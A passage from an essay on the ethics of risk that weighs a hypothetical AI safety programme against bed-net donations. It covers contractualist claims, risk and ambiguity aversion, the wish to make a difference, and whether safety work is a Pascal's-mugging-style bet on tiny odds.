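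That seems right for the risk in Arthur's case, which is 1 in 2 million. The risk in the running example is 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times as large. Donating a kidney carries very roughly the same risk of death as the running example, and few people think anyone is obliged to donate, although the operation has other downsides too. So the test doesn't clearly exclude the smaller claims in the running example.

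### Problems with discounting shared risks

Curran's treatment of shared risk is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose one programme protects everyone from separate accidents, and another protects everyone from a single catastrophe. Each cuts every person's chance of death by 1 in 10,000. No individual has a personal reason to prefer the first programme, yet on Curran's *ex post* reading, thousands of strong claims support the first and almost none support the second. That is an odd result for a theory based on what can be justified to each person. Curran replies that an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what will probably happen, and that Arthur can't honestly tell the ten patients that he expects to save someone else.

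A decision-maker could also discount for probability later, after checking whether the harms are comparable and, if they are, adding up the claims. Both sides in the running example face death, so the decision-maker would add up the 4 billion claims and then discount the total to the equivalent of 800,000.

Curran objects that this order would make the theory absurdly cautious. A new flight path might save many people time but create a tiny risk that a plane would fall on an island's only inhabitant. Under this order, the flights could never go ahead, because no amount of convenience could outweigh an undiscounted death. This is a good reason not to use the rule everywhere, but a weaker reason to reject it when both options prevent deaths.

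In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a more damaging objection. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's 10 million people. A government can pay either for engineering work that removes the danger or for a treatment that saves one patient, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism seems to require the government to treat Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept and offers two replies.

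One option is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. Work on one volcano will probably save nobody, but work on hundreds of volcanoes, rivers and earthquake zones will almost certainly save lives. This defence can't easily be applied to AI safety on its own. If all the world's safety work halved a 10% risk, it would have only a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A government could include AI in its general disaster programme, which would be nearly certain to save lives, but Curran points out that the same reasoning could justify a project that contributed nothing.

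Her other answer depends on why the odds of saving anyone are low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, so their benefit is uncertain mainly because no one knows whether an earthquake will come. She thinks attempts to shape the far future are different because people can't reliably control it. Some AI safety work is more like the buildings. Food plans that worked would save people in any catastrophe that caused famine, which is why the table's claims for cutting the death toll are 100 times as strong as those for lowering the chance of a catastrophe. Alignment research is more like the far-future projects, since it might fail even if the danger is real.

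Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes another way to discount claims, which is to shrink them for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, but not for people's ignorance of the facts. Much of the 2% in the running example may be ignorance, because nobody yet knows whether the methods developers now use will reliably produce safe systems. If they won't, the victims' claims could be much stronger than 0.02%, but if they will, there may be no victims to make claims. Someone deciding today would still need a way to choose without knowing which is true.

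Curran thinks a plausible moral theory should forbid letting the man die to keep a train on time, but should also at least permit work on catastrophic risks. She suggests that there may be no moral theory that consistently does both.

### Aversion to the worst outcomes

A person can accept adding up lives and still dislike risk. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish being averse to risk in how well the world goes from being averse to risk in how much good you do yourself, two attitudes that people often confuse.

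Someone with the first attitude gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, such as the death of half of humanity. In the running example, the nets save 2.5 times as many expected lives as the AI programme, so the programme is the better choice for anyone who counts each death in the catastrophe as more than 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary death.

An agent needs a fairly strong aversion to catastrophe to choose safety work over the nets. Suppose the value of an outcome rises with the logarithm of the number of people alive, so that each further loss matters more as fewer people remain. Losing 4 billion of 8.2 billion people is then about 1.4 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths in an otherwise intact world. The programme would be worth about 1.1 million ordinary lives, still fewer than the nets would save. An agent who counted each death in the catastrophe three times would value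 the programme at 2.4 million lives and choose safety work.

Greaves and colleagues warn that this kind of risk aversion could count against a project that lowers the chance of mass death, if the project also raises the chance of something worse, such as lasting misery for everyone.

### The wish to make a difference

The second attitude has the opposite effect. The AI programme has a 99.98% chance of preventing no catastrophe, while the nets will almost certainly save a great many children. One simple way to model the wish to be confident of making a difference, which Greaves and colleagues use as an illustration, is to value a benefit by its square root:

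AI programme = 1/5,000 × √4 billion ≈ 13

bed nets = √2 million ≈ 1,414

On this scale, the programme is worth only as much as saving 160 people for certain. Cutting the death toll by 1% has a 2% chance of saving 40 million people, which is worth as much as saving 16,000 for certain, even though both AI projects save 800,000 lives in expectation.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude isn't pure benevolence, which they take to mean wanting the world to be better. They illustrate the conflict with a coin toss. The numbers give the total value of the world, and the last column shows how much the agent adds.

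| Choice | Heads | Tails | Difference the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

Options A and B each have a 50% chance of leading to a world worth 10. Otherwise, A leads to a world worth 20 and B to one worth 21, so B is better for the world. But someone who strongly wants to be sure of making a difference picks A.

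The attitude can also defeat its purpose when several people share it. Suppose two donors can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either none or four. Exactly one of the risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky option, they save four lives with no harm. But if each donor wants to be sure of personally saving someone, both will choose the safe option, and together they will save the same four lives but also do some harm.

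AI safety donors who fund different approaches to the same problem are in a similar position. Most will probably fund something that achieves nothing, but together they are more likely to fund an approach that works. The parallel is imperfect because every approach might fail.

Greaves and colleagues don't say that wanting to make a difference is wrong. It is reasonable for people to want their own lives to be meaningful. But a donor who prefers nets for this reason is acting partly on a preference about their own role, which is separate from the simpler reason that nets save more expected lives.

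### Aversion to unknown probabilities

People also tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. For example, many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. In the most extreme form of ambiguity aversion, a person judges each option by the plausible probability that makes it look worst.

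The effect on the running example depends on what is unknown, and on whether the agent cares about how well the world goes or about how much difference they make.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is known to be 2%, but safety work might reduce it by anywhere from 0.1% to 10% in relative terms. The programme would then save between 80,000 and 8 million lives in expectation. An extremely cautious agent would count only the 80,000 and buy bed nets instead.

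Now suppose we know that the programme cuts the risk by 1%, but the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Someone who is cautious about the world focuses on the worst estimate, 10%, which means 400 million expected deaths. The programme then saves 4 million people and the nets save 2 million, so they choose safety work. Someone who is cautious about making a difference focuses on 0.1%, where the programme saves only 40,000 people, so they choose the nets.

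When people each want their own effect to be known, they can again leave the group worse off. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, two people bet on opposite colours, and a win saves slightly more lives if the ball is drawn from the urn with an unknown mix of colours. If both bet on that urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they face no uncertainty about how many lives they save. Each would still avoid that urn if they thought only about their own bet.

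### Whether safety work is a bet on tiny odds

Critics sometimes compare the case for safety work to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward for it. If the promised reward is large enough, its expected value favours handing over the wallet even when the odds of receiving it are tiny. Most people think that reasoning is flawed, and Curran sees blocking such arguments as an advantage of the *ex post* view.

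Whether the comparison fits depends on which probability the critic has in mind. In the running example, there are three:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI causes the catastrophe | 1 in 50 |
| The $10 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 5,000 |
| A $5,000 gift to the programme prevents it | 1 in 10 billion |

Only the third of these probabilities is tiny. The first is about as likely as drawing a particular card from a full pack. Some forecasts are lower and some are several times higher, and there are good reasons to doubt them all, but no expert or superforecaster median for 2050 is nearly as small as a mugger's odds. The second is smaller than the volcano's 1 in 2,000, but governments still plan for disasters that unlikely.

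A rule of ignoring tiny probabilities therefore gives strange results if each donor applies it alone. Two million people giving $5,000 each could fund the whole programme. If each ignored any chance below one in a million, nobody would give, even if they all thought a 1-in-5,000 chance of saving 4 billion people was worth $10 billion. Greaves and colleagues make the related point that one donor's gift has only a tiny chance of making the difference to whether humanity goes extinct, though the chance of extinction itself may be much larger.

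The same reasoning applies to voting. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people. A vote for that candidate is then worth $3,300 to the country on average, although it will almost certainly not change the result. Few people think the tiny chance makes voting irrational for someone who cares about the country. The comparison is imperfect, though, because voters together are certain to decide who wins, while all the safety donors together might have no effect on whether a catastrophe happens.

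Unlike the AI programme, vaccination is also almost sure to save lives. If a vaccine removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of 10 million people, and their risks are independent, it will save very close to 1,000 lives, even though each person gets the same protection as from the AI programme. Safety work is more like stockpiling vaccine for a pandemic that may never come. The stockpile will probably go to waste, but it could save millions of people at once if the pandemic does come.

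The objection is stronger when nobody can say how a project would lower the risk. A donor can treat a $5,000 gift as one two-millionth of the programme and estimate that it saves 0.4 lives in expectation, but that estimate holds only if the whole programme cuts the risk by 1%. If the 1% figure is unsupported, dividing it among donors won't make it more believable. The mugger's promise deserves to be ignored because there is no reason to believe it, and so does a safety project with no plausible way of preventing deaths, however many people it is meant to protect.
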